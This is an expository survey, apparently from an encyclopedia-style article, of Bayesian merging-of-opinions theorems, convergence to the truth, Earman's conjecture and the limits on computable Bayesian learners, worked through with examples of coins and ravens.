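| Paula (half fair, half biased) | yes | yes | yes |
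| Ursula (evenly spread over all biases) | no | yes | yes |
| Victor (biased at 1, 2, 4, 8, ...) | no | no | yes |

The entries hold with Q-probability one.

A single prior can weakly merge with many others. Ursula's weakly merges with the prior of anyone who is certain of a particular bias. Noguchi shows that one prior can also weakly merge with every process in which the chances for the next toss depend only on the last k results, for some finite k. But no prior can fully merge even with all the fixed biases. Someone certain that the bias is 0.37 gives probability 1 to a limiting frequency of 0.37, so a prior that fully merged with hers would have to give that frequency positive probability. The same holds for every other bias, but there are uncountably many biases, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many mutually exclusive events.

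Weak merging has a limit too. For any prior, some process always produces whichever result that prior makes less probable, so the prior's forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 every time. Noguchi gives an exact condition for when one prior can weakly merge with every process in a collection. The condition uses conditioning rules, each of which sorts all possible past records into finitely many classes, for example by the result of the last toss. Such a prior exists if and only if there is a countable list of these rules such that, for each process and each margin of error, some rule's classes eventually fix the chances of the next result to within that margin.

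Opinions may never fully merge if forecasts approach each other slowly. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that under absolute continuity, the gap between next-observation forecasts shrinks like 1/√t at almost all times t, and that if the gap shrinks as fast as 1/t, absolute continuity must hold. Ursula's forecasts of a fair coin are typically off by about 1/(2√t), or 0.005 after ten thousand tosses, and this error shrinks too slowly to guarantee agreement about the infinite future.

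For independent observations, a 1948 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's sharply separates opinions that merge from those that don't. QuantEcon illustrates it with normally distributed observations, and the same reasoning covers coins. If someone believes that toss number m has a chance of heads of 1/2 + 1/(4m), her opinions and Quentin's will merge. If she believes that the chance is 1/2 + 1/(4√m), their forecasts still converge, but the small differences add up, and each of them is certain of some claim about the whole stream that the other gives probability zero.

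### How much agreement does the theorem assume?

Earman complained that absolute continuity requires the parties to agree in advance about what has probability zero, so the theorem assumes much of the agreement it is supposed to explain. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, make a similar criticism by using bets to prove the theorem in a different way.

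Suppose Quentin is sure that a coin is fair, and Bella is sure that it lands heads nine times in ten. On every toss he pays her $1.50 for heads and she pays him $3.50 for tails. Each expects to gain an average of a dollar a toss, and by the law of large numbers each is certain of averaging that gain in the long run. Since one's gain is the other's loss, each gives probability 1 to a long-run result to which the other gives probability 0.

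Miller and Sanchirico show how to do the same for any persistent disagreement. If two people keep differing by at least some fixed amount, they can bet on infinitely many events, each settled before the next bet begins, and both expect to profit from every bet. Because they differ by at least that amount, the stakes can be bounded, so a law of large numbers applies. Each person is then certain of coming out ahead, so absolute continuity fails. Absolute continuity therefore rules out persistent disagreement, which is Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

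On this account the assumption is strong. If a long-run average has a particular value with P-probability one, absolute continuity requires Q to give that value probability one too, and the same holds for every other statistic computable from the stream. The assumption looks milder than it is because people think of finite cases. Giving equal probability to every possible run of twenty tosses is open-minded, and every prior over such runs is absolutely continuous with respect to it. Extending the same idea to infinite streams yields Quentin's prior, which gives probability one to a limiting frequency of 1/2.

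One proposed remedy is for everyone to start with the same countable list of possible streams and give each a positive probability. Miller and Sanchirico answer that people would first have to agree on one of uncountably many possible lists, and that this would account for most of their later agreement. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, they also prove that for two priors drawn at random, under a broad definition of "at random", the probability that they have any chance of even weakly merging is zero.

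Scientists in the same field have read the same textbooks and use similar statistical models, so their priors are not random draws. Earman considered the idea that shared decisions about what gets probability zero help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this is close to begging the question if the issue is whether real scientists' priors satisfy the absolute continuity condition. They also deny that rationality demands this, since over infinite data streams there is no prior with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous.

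Absolute continuity also does not measure how close two opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it fails if one person gives an event probability 0.000001 and another gives it zero, but that probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 don't violate it. When the condition holds, the theorem reconciles even people who start very far apart, and when it fails, the disagreement may be as harmless as Ursula and Quentin's over an exact limiting frequency. Earman's complaint is strongest when one person gives probability zero to an event that somebody else seriously believes in.

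### Agreement in a larger group

Even if the opinions of every two people in a group eventually merge, there may be no time by which the whole group agrees. Suppose the group contains one person for every credence strictly between 0 and 1 that Paula's coin is biased. Any two of them will merge. But after ten heads in twenty tosses, the person who began at 0.999999 still gives the bias a probability of about 0.97. However many balanced tosses follow, someone who began even closer to 1 will still give it a probability at least that high.

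If the group's credences run only from 0.01 to 0.99, the same twenty tosses bring everybody below 0.004. Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* sets out the general result, which Schervish and Seidenfeld proved in 1990. If a set of priors consists of all the weighted averages of finitely many mutually absolutely continuous priors, the whole set merges uniformly, because no two members are ever further apart than the two extreme priors that differ most. This group's priors form such a set, since they are all weighted averages of the two most extreme. For larger sets of priors, Schervish and Seidenfeld could in general prove only weaker kinds of merging.

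They also concluded that people can reach consensus without conditionalizing on their own priors. A group member could adopt a different member's posterior every day and still end up agreeing with the rest. Stewart and Nielsen doubt that this reveals much, since someone who conditionalized and then added an error of up to 1/n on the nth day would also end up agreeing.

They think the result is more useful for pooling opinions. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished the consensus people adopt before inquiry, by keeping the views they share and suspending judgement on the rest, from the consensus that inquiry produces. Three people whose credences in the bias are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.99 could start with the range from 0.01 to 0.99 as the group's opinion, which commits them to very little. As they toss the coin, the range narrows. The same mathematics applies to one person who holds a range of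 credences because they cannot settle on a precise one.

### Consensus or polarization

Over a short run, shared evidence can drive two Bayesians apart. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which two people disagree about some event, say that the card in a sealed envelope is red. One gives it a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. They are about to see the toss of a coin that both consider fair, and both give a probability of 1/2 to the claim "either the coin lands heads and the card is red, or it lands tails and the card is black". The coin lands heads. The claim is now true only if the card is red, so the first person lowers its probability to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.9.

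In general, evidence pushes two people further apart on a claim when the one who gives the claim the higher probability thinks the evidence more likely if the claim is true, while the other thinks it more likely if the claim is false. If they start with the same probability, as they do here, it doesn't matter which of them thinks which. In a well-known 1979 experiment, people with opposite views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and ended up more opposed than before. Psychologists described such behaviour as contrary to any reasonable way of using evidence. Nielsen and Stewart's examples show that polarization alone doesn't prove anyone irrational, though they don't show that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

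Nielsen and Stewart prove that two Bayesians may never come to agree, even with unlimited shared evidence. Let their priors be P and Q. P is always a mixture of a component that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with weight δ, and a component that is singular to Q, with weight 1 − δ. Singular means that the component gives probability 1 to some event to which Q gives probability 0. Suppose Q gives positive probability to every finite sequence of observations to which P does. According to P, their opinions then merge with probability δ, and the distance between their opinions approaches 1 with probability 1 − δ.

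For example, Paula's prior is an equal mixture of a fair coin and a biased one, so she gives probability 1/2 to eventually agreeing with Quentin and 1/2 to complete polarization. She gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or swings back and forth forever. It also follows that absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for someone to be certain of merging, which Kalai and Lehrer had proved earlier.

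Nielsen and Stewart conclude that Bayesians must either accept that rational people can disagree forever on the same evidence or restrict which priors count as rational. Requiring credences to match known chances isn't enough of a restriction, because it fixes only a small part of most priors. "Polarization" is a strong word for some of the cases that the law covers. Quentin and Ursula are always at the maximum distance, but after enough balanced tosses they give nearly the same probability to heads on the next one. Paula and Quentin's polarization is more damaging, because after a long run of mostly heads she gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.9 and he still gives it 0.5.

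### When the evidence is itself uncertain

All these results assume that people learn each observation with certainty. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on uncertain observations. Suppose Paula sees the first toss in bad light and is 80 per cent sure that it landed heads. Her credence in the bias would be 0.643 if she knew the toss was heads and 0.167 if she knew it was tails. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.643 + 0.2 × 0.167, which is about 0.55.

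Simon Huttegger proved a merging theorem for this rule in 2015, which Stewart and Nielsen extend to sets of priors. Besides absolute continuity, it requires that the two people take the same new probabilities from each experience, that each person's later probabilities average out to their present ones, and that events with a tiny prior probability never become probable. The last condition is so demanding that someone who learned every toss of a fair coin for certain would violate it, since each particular run of a thousand tosses was extremely improbable at the start. So Huttegger's theorem suits experience that stays vague, and it doesn't replace Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for clear experience.

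Under Huttegger's conditions, people agree in the limit but need not become certain of anything. If nobody ever gets a better look at the first toss, Paula and her companions may all remain 80 per cent sure that it landed heads, even if it landed tails.

### Agreeing on something false

Perfectly clear evidence can also lead people to agree on a falsehood. Suppose Paula and a friend are both sure that a coin is either fair or has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and the friend begins with odds of nine to one on the bias. Their priors are mutually absolutely continuous, so each is certain of merging with the other. In fact the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.7. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, each person's odds on the bias are about 0.0008 times what they were at the start. Both now give more than 99 per cent to a fair coin, and more tosses will make them surer of it and bring their opinions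 closer together.

Bayesians can come to agree on a wrong model when none of them considers the true one. In a QuantEcon example, an agent who considers only two models, both wrong, comes to believe in whichever is closer to the true process by a standard measure of statistical distance. Two such agents with different starting odds would reach the same wrong conclusion. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not guarantee that their predictions will approach the truth, because both gave probability zero to the way the process actually behaves. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2008) proves versions of merging that hold for individual data streams.

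Even people who include the truth among their possibilities may come to agree with each other without fully merging with the truth. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who starts at 0.89, each with a prior spread over all biases between 0 and 1. They watch tosses of a coin whose real chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next one are close to the truth and differ by only about 0.01. The distance between their opinions about the whole future has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23 and is heading to zero. But both have given probability zero throughout to the true limiting frequency, exactly 0.65.

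## Can a Bayesian miss a truth that some other method is sure to find?

A Bayesian can miss a truth that a much simpler method is sure to find. If all ravens are black, the bold method settles on the right answer, but an ornithologist with the coin prior never does. This counts against her prior, but not yet against conditionalization. Conditionalization would be at fault if another method could settle a question on which every prior failed. In *Bayes or Bust?*, John Earman conjectured that there is no such question.

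### Priors that cannot learn a generalization

Even an ordinary prior can give a generalization probability zero. Ursula, who spread her credence evenly over all the biases of a coin, might treat the proportion of black ravens in an endless population the same way. After seeing a thousand black ravens, she gives the next one a probability of 1001/1002 of being black. But after n black ravens, the probability that the next N are all black is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). For the next thousand ravens that is about 1/2, and it approaches zero as N grows. So Ursula is certain that a nonblack raven will eventually turn up, and she will stay certain of it even if all ravens are black. Marcus Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls this the zero prior problem and rejects a solution proposed by the philosopher Patrick Maher.

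A Bayesian can avoid missing the truth of "all ravens are black" by giving it any positive prior probability. After n black ravens, the posterior is the prior divided by the probability that the first n ravens are all black. Under countable additivity, that probability shrinks towards the prior, so the posterior approaches 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves a similar result for generalizations about the whole numbers in a rich formal language.

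A positive prior is not always enough, though. Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether every even-numbered raven is black, and gives this a probability of 1/2. If it is true, she regards each odd-numbered raven as the toss of a fair coin. If it is false, she expects exactly one nonblack raven, and gives probability 1/(j(j + 1)) to its being the j-th even-numbered one. After 2m black ravens, her posterior for the hypothesis is

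(m + 1) / (m + 1 + 2ᵐ),

which is 1/2 after two ravens, about 0.16 after ten and about 0.01 after twenty. If all ravens are black, she becomes certain that some even-numbered raven is not, although she never sees one.

The odd-numbered ravens mislead her because a long run of black ones would be very unlikely if her hypothesis were true, but is just what she expects if it is false. A method that ignored the odd-numbered ravens, and returned "true" until an even-numbered one turned out not to be black, would eventually settle on the right answer on every stream. Her prior fails only on the all-black stream, but if she treated ravens 1, 5, 9 and so on as coin tosses whether or not the hypothesis is true, she would fail on uncountably many streams, like the agent that Juhl and Kelly described. If she treated all the odd-numbered ravens that way, they would not affect her opinion, and she would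 find the truth on every stream.

### Bait and switch

For some questions, every method fails on some data stream, so a Bayesian who fails on them does no worse than anyone else. The standard example is "Only finitely many ravens are not black." Belot proves that every prior fails on some stream for questions of this kind, using an argument he credits to Kelly and Glymour's *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989). To succeed by his lenient test, the posterior need only eventually stay at 1/2 or above if the hypothesis is true, and below 1/2 if it is false.

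The demon who chooses which ravens a method sees can defeat a Bayesian in the same way, by watching her posterior instead of a verdict. He shows her black ravens until her posterior reaches 1/2, then nonblack ones until it drops below 1/2, and so on. If at some stage it never crosses 1/2 again, he keeps showing her the same colour forever, and she is wrong on that stream. Otherwise the stream contains infinitely many nonblack ravens, yet her posterior keeps returning to 1/2 or more.

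Belot shows how to make the posterior rise and fall repeatedly for a particular prior. This prior is an equal mixture of Ada's coin prior and Beth's prior, which gives the streams on her list probabilities of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on. Every new raven halves Ada's share of the probability. A raven that also contradicts the most probable of Beth's remaining streams cuts Beth's share to a tenth or less. The demon can therefore lower the posterior by repeatedly contradicting whichever of those streams is then most probable. To raise it, he picks any stream on Beth's list that fits the record so far and follows it. That stream keeps its share while Ada's keeps halving.

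### Becoming certain of a falsehood

No method decides whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack, but a simple method verifies it in the limit by returning "true" whenever the latest raven is black and "false" otherwise. A Bayesian might hope to do as well, with a posterior that stays above 1/2 from some point on if and only if the hypothesis is true.

Clara's prior does not do this. She gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the colours are determined by tosses of a fair coin, in which case there will be infinitely many nonblack ravens. She divides the other half among streams in which ravens 1, 4, 9 and so on up to some last square k² are nonblack and all the rest are black. The stream whose last nonblack raven is number k² gets probability 1/2 × 1/2ᵏ.

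Suppose that the nonblack ravens are exactly those at square numbers, without end. Clara's hypothesis that only finitely many are nonblack is then false. After four ravens, the coin's share of her probability is 1/2 × 1/16, or 1/32, and her streams that stop at 4 or later have a combined share of 1/4. Her posterior for the hypothesis is therefore 1/4 divided by 9/32, which is 8/9. After nine ravens it is 128/129, and after sixteen it is 8192/8193. It never falls, because a black raven between two squares halves the coin's share and leaves the streams' share unchanged, while a nonblack raven at a square halves both. Her probability for the false hypothesis approaches 1. The simple method returns "false" at every square, so it never settles on "true".

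Clara's prior allows the hypothesis to be false only if a coin generates the record, and a coin would be very unlikely to produce such a regular one. Her prior gives probability zero to the pattern continuing forever, so her failure on that stream doesn't contradict the convergence theorem. She also fails on some streams where the hypothesis is true. For instance, if the first raven is black, only the coin's streams remain possible under her prior, and her posterior for the hypothesis is zero from then on.

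Diane also gives half her credence to the coin, but she divides the other half among all the streams with finitely many nonblack ravens. Each stream's share is proportional to 1/4ⁿ, where n is the position of its last nonblack raven, or 0 if it has none. For each n ≥ 1, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such streams, so their combined share is proportional to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the total over all n is finite. When the latest raven is number m and is not black, her posterior that only finitely many ravens are nonblack is exactly 1/(2ᵐ + 1). The two of them get very different results on the stream whose nonblack ravens are at the square-numbered positions.

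| Ravens seen | Clara's posterior for "only finitely many are nonblack" | Diane's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 1/17 |
| 9 | 128/129 | 1/513 |
| 16 | 8192/8193 | 1/65,537 |

Diane also does as well as the simple method on every other stream. If the hypothesis is false, each nonblack raven again lowers her posterior to 1/(2ᵐ + 1), where m is that raven's number, so her posterior never settles above 1/2. If the hypothesis is true and the last nonblack raven is number m, each later black raven halves the coin's share, while the stream on which all the rest are black keeps its share. Her posterior passes 1/2 at raven number 2m + 1 and approaches 1. She succeeds because she treats alike all streams that have their last nonblack raven at the same position. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ records of m ravens that end in a nonblack one, so none of them can receive much of the probability of 1/2 that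 she gives to the hypothesis.

The demon can still prevent Diane from deciding the question. If he puts the nonblack ravens at numbers 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, her posterior is about 0.99 after fifteen ravens and 1/65,537 after sixteen. After 63 ravens it is within a billionth of 1, and after 64 it is almost zero.

So Clara's trouble comes from her choice of prior, and Diane's remaining trouble comes from the question. Conditionalization itself does not prevent success in either case.

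### Earman's conjecture

Earman conjectured that if any method is reliable for a question, some prior makes conditionalization reliable for it too. Cory Juhl proved much of this in the 1990s. His *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* (1993) shows that every solvable problem of a general type has a prior that solves it, though not every prior does. In *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities* (1996), Juhl calls such a result a "Bayesian Completeness Theorem". The theorem covers data streams with two possible observations, such as black and nonblack.

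Oliver Schulte's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in June 2026, describes the general case as open. His earlier *Means-Ends Rationality and Categorical Imperatives in Empirical Inquiry* called the extension to more observations an important open question. For hypotheses that are decidable in the limit, though, a direct construction turns any reliable method into a reliable prior, given any finite or countable list of possible observations.

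We choose an admissible stream on which the method's verdict before any evidence is true, or any admissible stream if there is none. We give this favourite half of the total probability. We then divide the other half among all the ways an admissible stream could first depart from the favourite, giving each way a positive share. A departure consists of a position and an unexpected observation at that position, so there are only countably many.

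We then repeat the procedure inside each share. We choose an admissible stream that begins with the record up to and including the departure and makes the method's verdict on that record true, and we give this new favourite three-quarters of the share. We divide the remaining quarter among the departures from the new favourite. At the next level each favourite gets seven-eighths of its share, then fifteen-sixteenths, and so on. All the probability ends up on countably many streams.

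A Bayesian with this prior reaches the truth on every admissible stream. If the actual stream is one of the favourites, it has positive probability, so she becomes nearly certain of it and hence of the right answer. Otherwise the actual stream departs from one favourite after another. After each departure, most of her probability moves to a new favourite, and the proportion gets closer to 1 each time. Her opinion of the hypothesis is then close to the method's verdict at the latest departure. The method is reliable, so its verdicts are right from some point on. After that point a suitable favourite always exists, because the actual stream itself makes the verdict true.

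For the bold method, the construction gives half the probability to the all-black stream and spreads the rest over the possible positions of the first nonblack raven, much as the halving prior does. The construction does not cover observations that vary continuously, such as exact measurements of length. A countably additive prior can't give positive probability to each of uncountably many first observations, and conditioning on one with probability zero would mean dividing by zero, so conditionalization would need a different definition.

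This makes the conjecture true for a wide class of questions, but it does little to support Bayesianism as a guide to inquiry, because somebody made the prior reliable by copying a reliable method they already had. The prior can also be absurd as a description of anyone's beliefs. An inquirer whose forecasts of the entire future had failed ten times would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the eleventh.

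For each decidable question, there is a prior with which a Bayesian can settle it, but no single prior works for all such questions. Any hypothesis that the complete record will be exactly one particular stream is easy to decide, by returning "true" until an observation contradicts it. There are uncountably many of these hypotheses, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. If one of the others is true, a Bayesian with that prior never learns it.

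Learning theorists avoid this difficulty because they choose a method for one question at a time. If someone used the simple rule for every stream at once, then after seeing a thousand black ravens she would accept uncountably many incompatible accounts of the future. A Bayesian misses some truths because she has to fit all her opinions into one coherent set of probabilities.

### Choosing a prior because it works

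Juhl concludes from his theorem that where some method is sure to find the truth, one ought to use a prior that is also sure to find it, if such a prior exists. This would answer the complaint that subjective Bayesians have no principled way to rule out priors that lead to foolish inductive behaviour. Schulte likewise sees reliability as the kind of objective constraint on degrees of belief that critics of subjective Bayesianism have asked for.

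Juhl compares his proposal with two better-known ones. The first is to "leave the door ajar" by giving no serious possibility a probability of zero. This condition would have excluded the coin prior, but the ornithologist who asked about even-numbered ravens gave her hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and still became certain that it was false. The second is to maximize entropy, which means choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits what one knows. Someone who knows nothing about the ravens would then give the same probability to every possible record of a given length, which is the coin prior again.

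A Bayesian may object that she has no reason to adopt Juhl's rule, because her own prior gives probability zero to the streams on which she fails. In response, Juhl's 1993 paper gives a consistency proof, which shows that an ideally rational agent can take failures of probability zero into account. The proof does not show that rationality requires this. Ada, who is certain that infinitely many ravens are nonblack, can still say that she sees no point in preparing for a case she is certain will not happen.

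Juhl's rule also gives an inquirer no reason to prefer the halving prior, which needs ten black ravens to reach 0.999, to the one that needs 998, because both are reliable for "all ravens are black". And because no prior is reliable for every decidable question, she has to apply the rule with particular questions in mind. One prior can be reliable for several questions, since the construction also works with a method that answers them all at once. But if she later becomes interested in a question that her prior may never settle, under the rule she should prefer a different prior, even though her beliefs about ravens have not changed.

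### Ranking possibilities without numbers

Logicians have settled a version of Earman's question for people whose beliefs have no numerical degrees. In their model, a person ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility. When evidence arrives, she discards the states it rules out and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible states that remain. This method obeys the AGM axioms, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which require people to change their beliefs no more than needed to accommodate the evidence.

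Someone who follows these axioms never abandons a belief that the evidence does not contradict, so whether she reaches the truth can depend on her initial beliefs. Schulte's example is a physicist who initially believes that a certain kind of particle exists. No number of failed searches contradicts this belief, so if there is no such particle, she will never find out. If she initially believes that the particle does not exist, she will end up right either way, since discovering it would correct her.

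Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets prove in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) that every solvable problem can be solved with some ranking. Eric Martin and Daniel Osherson had proved a similar theorem in their book *Elements of Scientific Inquiry* (1998). But Baltag and his colleagues also show that some problems require a ranking in which possibilities become more and more plausible without end. The rankings that logicians normally use exclude this.

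To be sure of finding the truth, a person may have to start with no answer that she finds most plausible. Suppose a machine prints only whole numbers at or above some unknown starting number, in any order and with repetitions, and eventually prints all of them. The rule "the starting number is the lowest one printed so far" is sure to settle on the right answer. If the lowest number so far is 5, any starting number from 1 to 5 is still possible, so a person who follows this rule must find 5 more plausible than 4. By the same reasoning, she must find 6 more plausible than 5, 7 more plausible than 6, and so on. So before the machine prints anything, she finds no starting number most plausible.

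A Bayesian can't copy this ranking in her prior, because probabilities that kept rising would add up to more than 1. She doesn't need to, because her posterior also depends on how well each starting number predicts the printed ones. Suppose she thinks the machine prints its starting number half the time, the next number a quarter of the time, the one after that an eighth of the time, and so on. If the true starting number is 5, every printed number halves the odds of 4 against 5 and cuts the odds of 3 against 5 to a quarter. Once the machine has printed a 5, her posterior for 5 approaches 1, whatever order the numbers appear in and whatever positive probabilities she began with. This holds even if the machine does not print at random and her model is wrong.

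### When knowledge rules out the priors that work

A Bayesian may know something that rules out every reliable prior. Martin and Osherson describe a hypothesis about which some method is guaranteed to reach the truth, and consider Bayesians whose priors incorporate knowledge that certain events are probabilistically independent. Schulte reports that every such Bayesian could be in a world where the hypothesis is false but she gives it almost maximal belief infinitely often.

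A simpler example with swans shows how assuming independence can have this effect. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. The method that switches its conjecture when more than 70 per cent of the swans seen have the other colour is reliable under this condition. If an ornithologist treats the swans' colours as independent, she may give each swan a different chance of being white, but learning the colours of some swans does not change the chances she gives to the others.

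Whether all but finitely many swans are white does not depend on the first n swans, however large n is. So if a Bayesian takes the swans she has seen to be uninformative about those to come, her probability for this hypothesis never changes. But by the convergence theorem, she is certain that it will approach 1 or 0, so it must already be 1 or 0. She is therefore certain of one answer before she sees any swans, and if that answer is wrong she will never correct it. The general result is Kolmogorov's zero-one law.

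Schulte explains Martin and Osherson's argument using David Lewis's Principal Principle, which implies that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should have a degree of belief equal to that chance. Schulte extends the principle to people who know only that the true chances belong to some set of candidate distributions. Their degrees of belief, he says, should match one of the candidates. Martin and Osherson's example shows that sometimes reliable priors exist but none of them obeys the extended principle.

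The extended principle is hard to accept as it stands. Suppose someone knows that a coin is biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. If her degrees of belief had to match one of these two biases, she would have to be certain of it from the start, and no run of tosses could change her mind. The inquirer in Savage's theorem instead gives the two biases even odds, so her probabilities are an average of the two. A Bayesian will naturally say that knowing the possible biases should restrict what she averages over, but that the average itself need not match either one.

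A Bayesian can solve the swan problem by averaging two priors, each with weight 1/2. Both treat the colours as independent, but the first makes swan number n white with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the second makes it black with that probability. A white swan at number n multiplies the odds on the first prior by 2ⁿ − 1, and a black swan divides them by the same factor. These factors grow so quickly that once the exceptions run out, the later swans outweigh all the earlier ones, and the posterior approaches the truth on every admissible stream. The method is reliable, but its short-run conclusions are not sensible. After ten black swans followed by five white ones, the odds are about 3,500 to 1 that all but finitely many swans are white, while the 70 per cent rule would still favour black.

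This average no longer treats the colours as independent, since each white swan makes the next more likely to be white. A Bayesian can therefore give this reply if she believes that the objective chances are independent but doesn't know what they are, but not if she is convinced that the colour of one swan is no evidence about the colour of another. Learning from experience requires some such connection between past and future. The 70 per cent rule works without one only because it doesn't assign probabilities, which would have to be consistent with that conviction.

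Limited computing power, like independence, can prevent an agent from using a reliable prior. Juhl's 1993 paper also proves that his completeness result fails for agents with this limitation.

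## What does a Bayesian lose by being computable?

A reliable prior is useful only to someone who can calculate with it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most logicians accept, anyone following definite instructions can calculate only what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite list of instructions and unlimited time and memory. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* recommends studying Bayesians with this limit as a middle ground between ideal reasoners and people with realistic limits. Real people and computers have less time and memory, so they cannot do anything that these Bayesians cannot.

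We can number all the Turing machines, or programs for short, as 1, 2, 3 and so on. A data stream is computable if some program prints it, entry by entry, forever. Any stream that follows a definite rule is computable, but most streams are not, because there are only countably many programs.

Some programs print a few entries and then calculate forever without printing another. No program can tell these stuck programs from the rest. If one could, we could use it to list all the computable streams. Another program could then print a stream whose first entry is the opposite of stream 1's first entry, whose second is the opposite of stream 2's second, and so on. This stream would be computable, yet it would differ from every stream on the list. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization.

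### Putnam's computable demon

Putnam used diagonalization in his 1963 criticism of Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap aimed to define the degree to which any evidence confirms any hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) sets out two demands that Putnam made of such a definition. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next one will fit it should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there, because scientists would in time discover any such pattern. Second, the probabilities should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use the definition as a method.

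No prior meets both demands. Given a computable prior, a program can print a stream that defeats it. Before each raven, the program calculates the prior's probability that the next one will be black, given the record so far. If this is above 1/2, it makes the next raven nonblack, and otherwise it makes it black. The colour that occurs never had a probability above 1/2. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it can work with figures accurate to 0.05, and the colour that occurs never gets more than 0.55.)

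The stream that defeats a computable prior can be very simple. Suppose Ursula treats ravens like tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and each raven is black if she gave black a probability of at most 1/2 and nonblack otherwise. She starts at 1/2, so the first raven is black. Her probability rises to 2/3, so the second is nonblack, which brings it back to 1/2, so the third is black. The colours alternate forever, and Ursula never discovers the pattern. She could add the alternating stream to her prior, but the new prior would also be computable, so the same procedure would yield another stream that defeats it.

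The learning theorists' demon can defeat any forecaster. Putnam's construction shows that a computable demon is enough to defeat a computable forecaster, so she could still fail even if she knew that her data followed a computable rule.

Carnap replied that an inductive logic need only cover laws that make each result depend on a fixed number of the results just before it. He thought no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law about prime-numbered individuals. This restriction blocks Putnam's argument because one program can list all the deterministic laws of Carnap's kind. A computable prior can therefore learn them all, and the stream that defeats it obeys none of them. Putnam answered that scientists could discover the pattern in the primes, so a reconstruction of their reasoning should allow for it.

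Putnam thought that scientists escape the difficulty by using the hypothetico-deductive method, which predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the record. If anybody ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually adopts and keeps it. Sterkenburg answers that this method and the Bayesian one are in the same position. If a program supplies the proposals, Putnam's construction yields a computable pattern that the program never proposes. If people supply them, a Bayesian can spread her probability over the same proposals.

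### Averaging over all programs

A Bayesian who did not have to be computable could learn every computable pattern by giving each some positive probability. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes a more general mixture, which averages all the computable priors. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, if one of these priors gives the true chances, the mixture's forecasts approach the true chances with probability one. There is also a bound on how much worse the mixture can do than any computable rival on any stream. But the mixture is not itself computable, because any program that lists all the computable priors also lists some programs that get stuck.

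In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a mixture that does include such programs. A program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, but it cannot compute how close the approximations are. Sterkenburg argues that the mixture doesn't escape Putnam's argument. A forecast is one such probability divided by another, so its approximation can be too high or too low at any stage, and the forecasts are not computable even in the weaker sense of being approximable from below.

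One could use a computable approximation to the Solomonoff prior, but different approximations do not always converge to the same forecasts. *Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* concludes that supporters of Solomonoff prediction must either give up the promise that everyone will converge or accept that the ideal cannot guide the inferences of people or machines.

### Streams that contain their own number

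Putnam's argument applies to any program that always gives a forecast, whether or not it is Bayesian. A program that may run forever without giving a forecast is harder to defeat, because if it never forecasts the next raven, the demon is left waiting and never finishes his stream.

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot (2024) uses this difference to work out what Bayesian machines can and cannot learn. His main example, which goes back to work by Jānis Bārzdiņš and by Lenore and Manuel Blum in the 1970s, is a collection of streams he calls self-describing. Each begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k prints the whole stream. In terms of ravens, an ornithologist who counts the nonblack birds before the first black one learns the number of a program that outputs every later colour.

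A simple program learns all the self-describing streams. It forecasts "nonblack" until the first black raven appears, counts the k nonblack ravens before it, and then runs program k to forecast the rest. On each of these streams it makes exactly one mistake, at the first black raven. On other streams it can get stuck, because program k may never print anything.

Stephen Kleene's Recursion Theorem implies that there are many self-describing streams. Suppose a single recipe takes any number k and prints a stream that may depend on k. By the theorem, there is some k for which program number k prints exactly the stream that the recipe produces for k. So if the recipe always starts with k 0s and a 1, at least one of its streams is self-describing, whatever it prints after that.

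### Naming the right program

An inquirer might want to identify the program that generates the whole record instead of forecasting one raven at a time. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, proved that machines can solve some problems of inductive inference that no Bayesian machine can solve. They define a Bayesian as an inquirer who changes hypotheses by conditionalizing on the accumulated evidence. An uncomputable Bayesian can solve one of these problems, and a machine can behave like a Bayesian on it, but no machine that behaves like a Bayesian can solve it.

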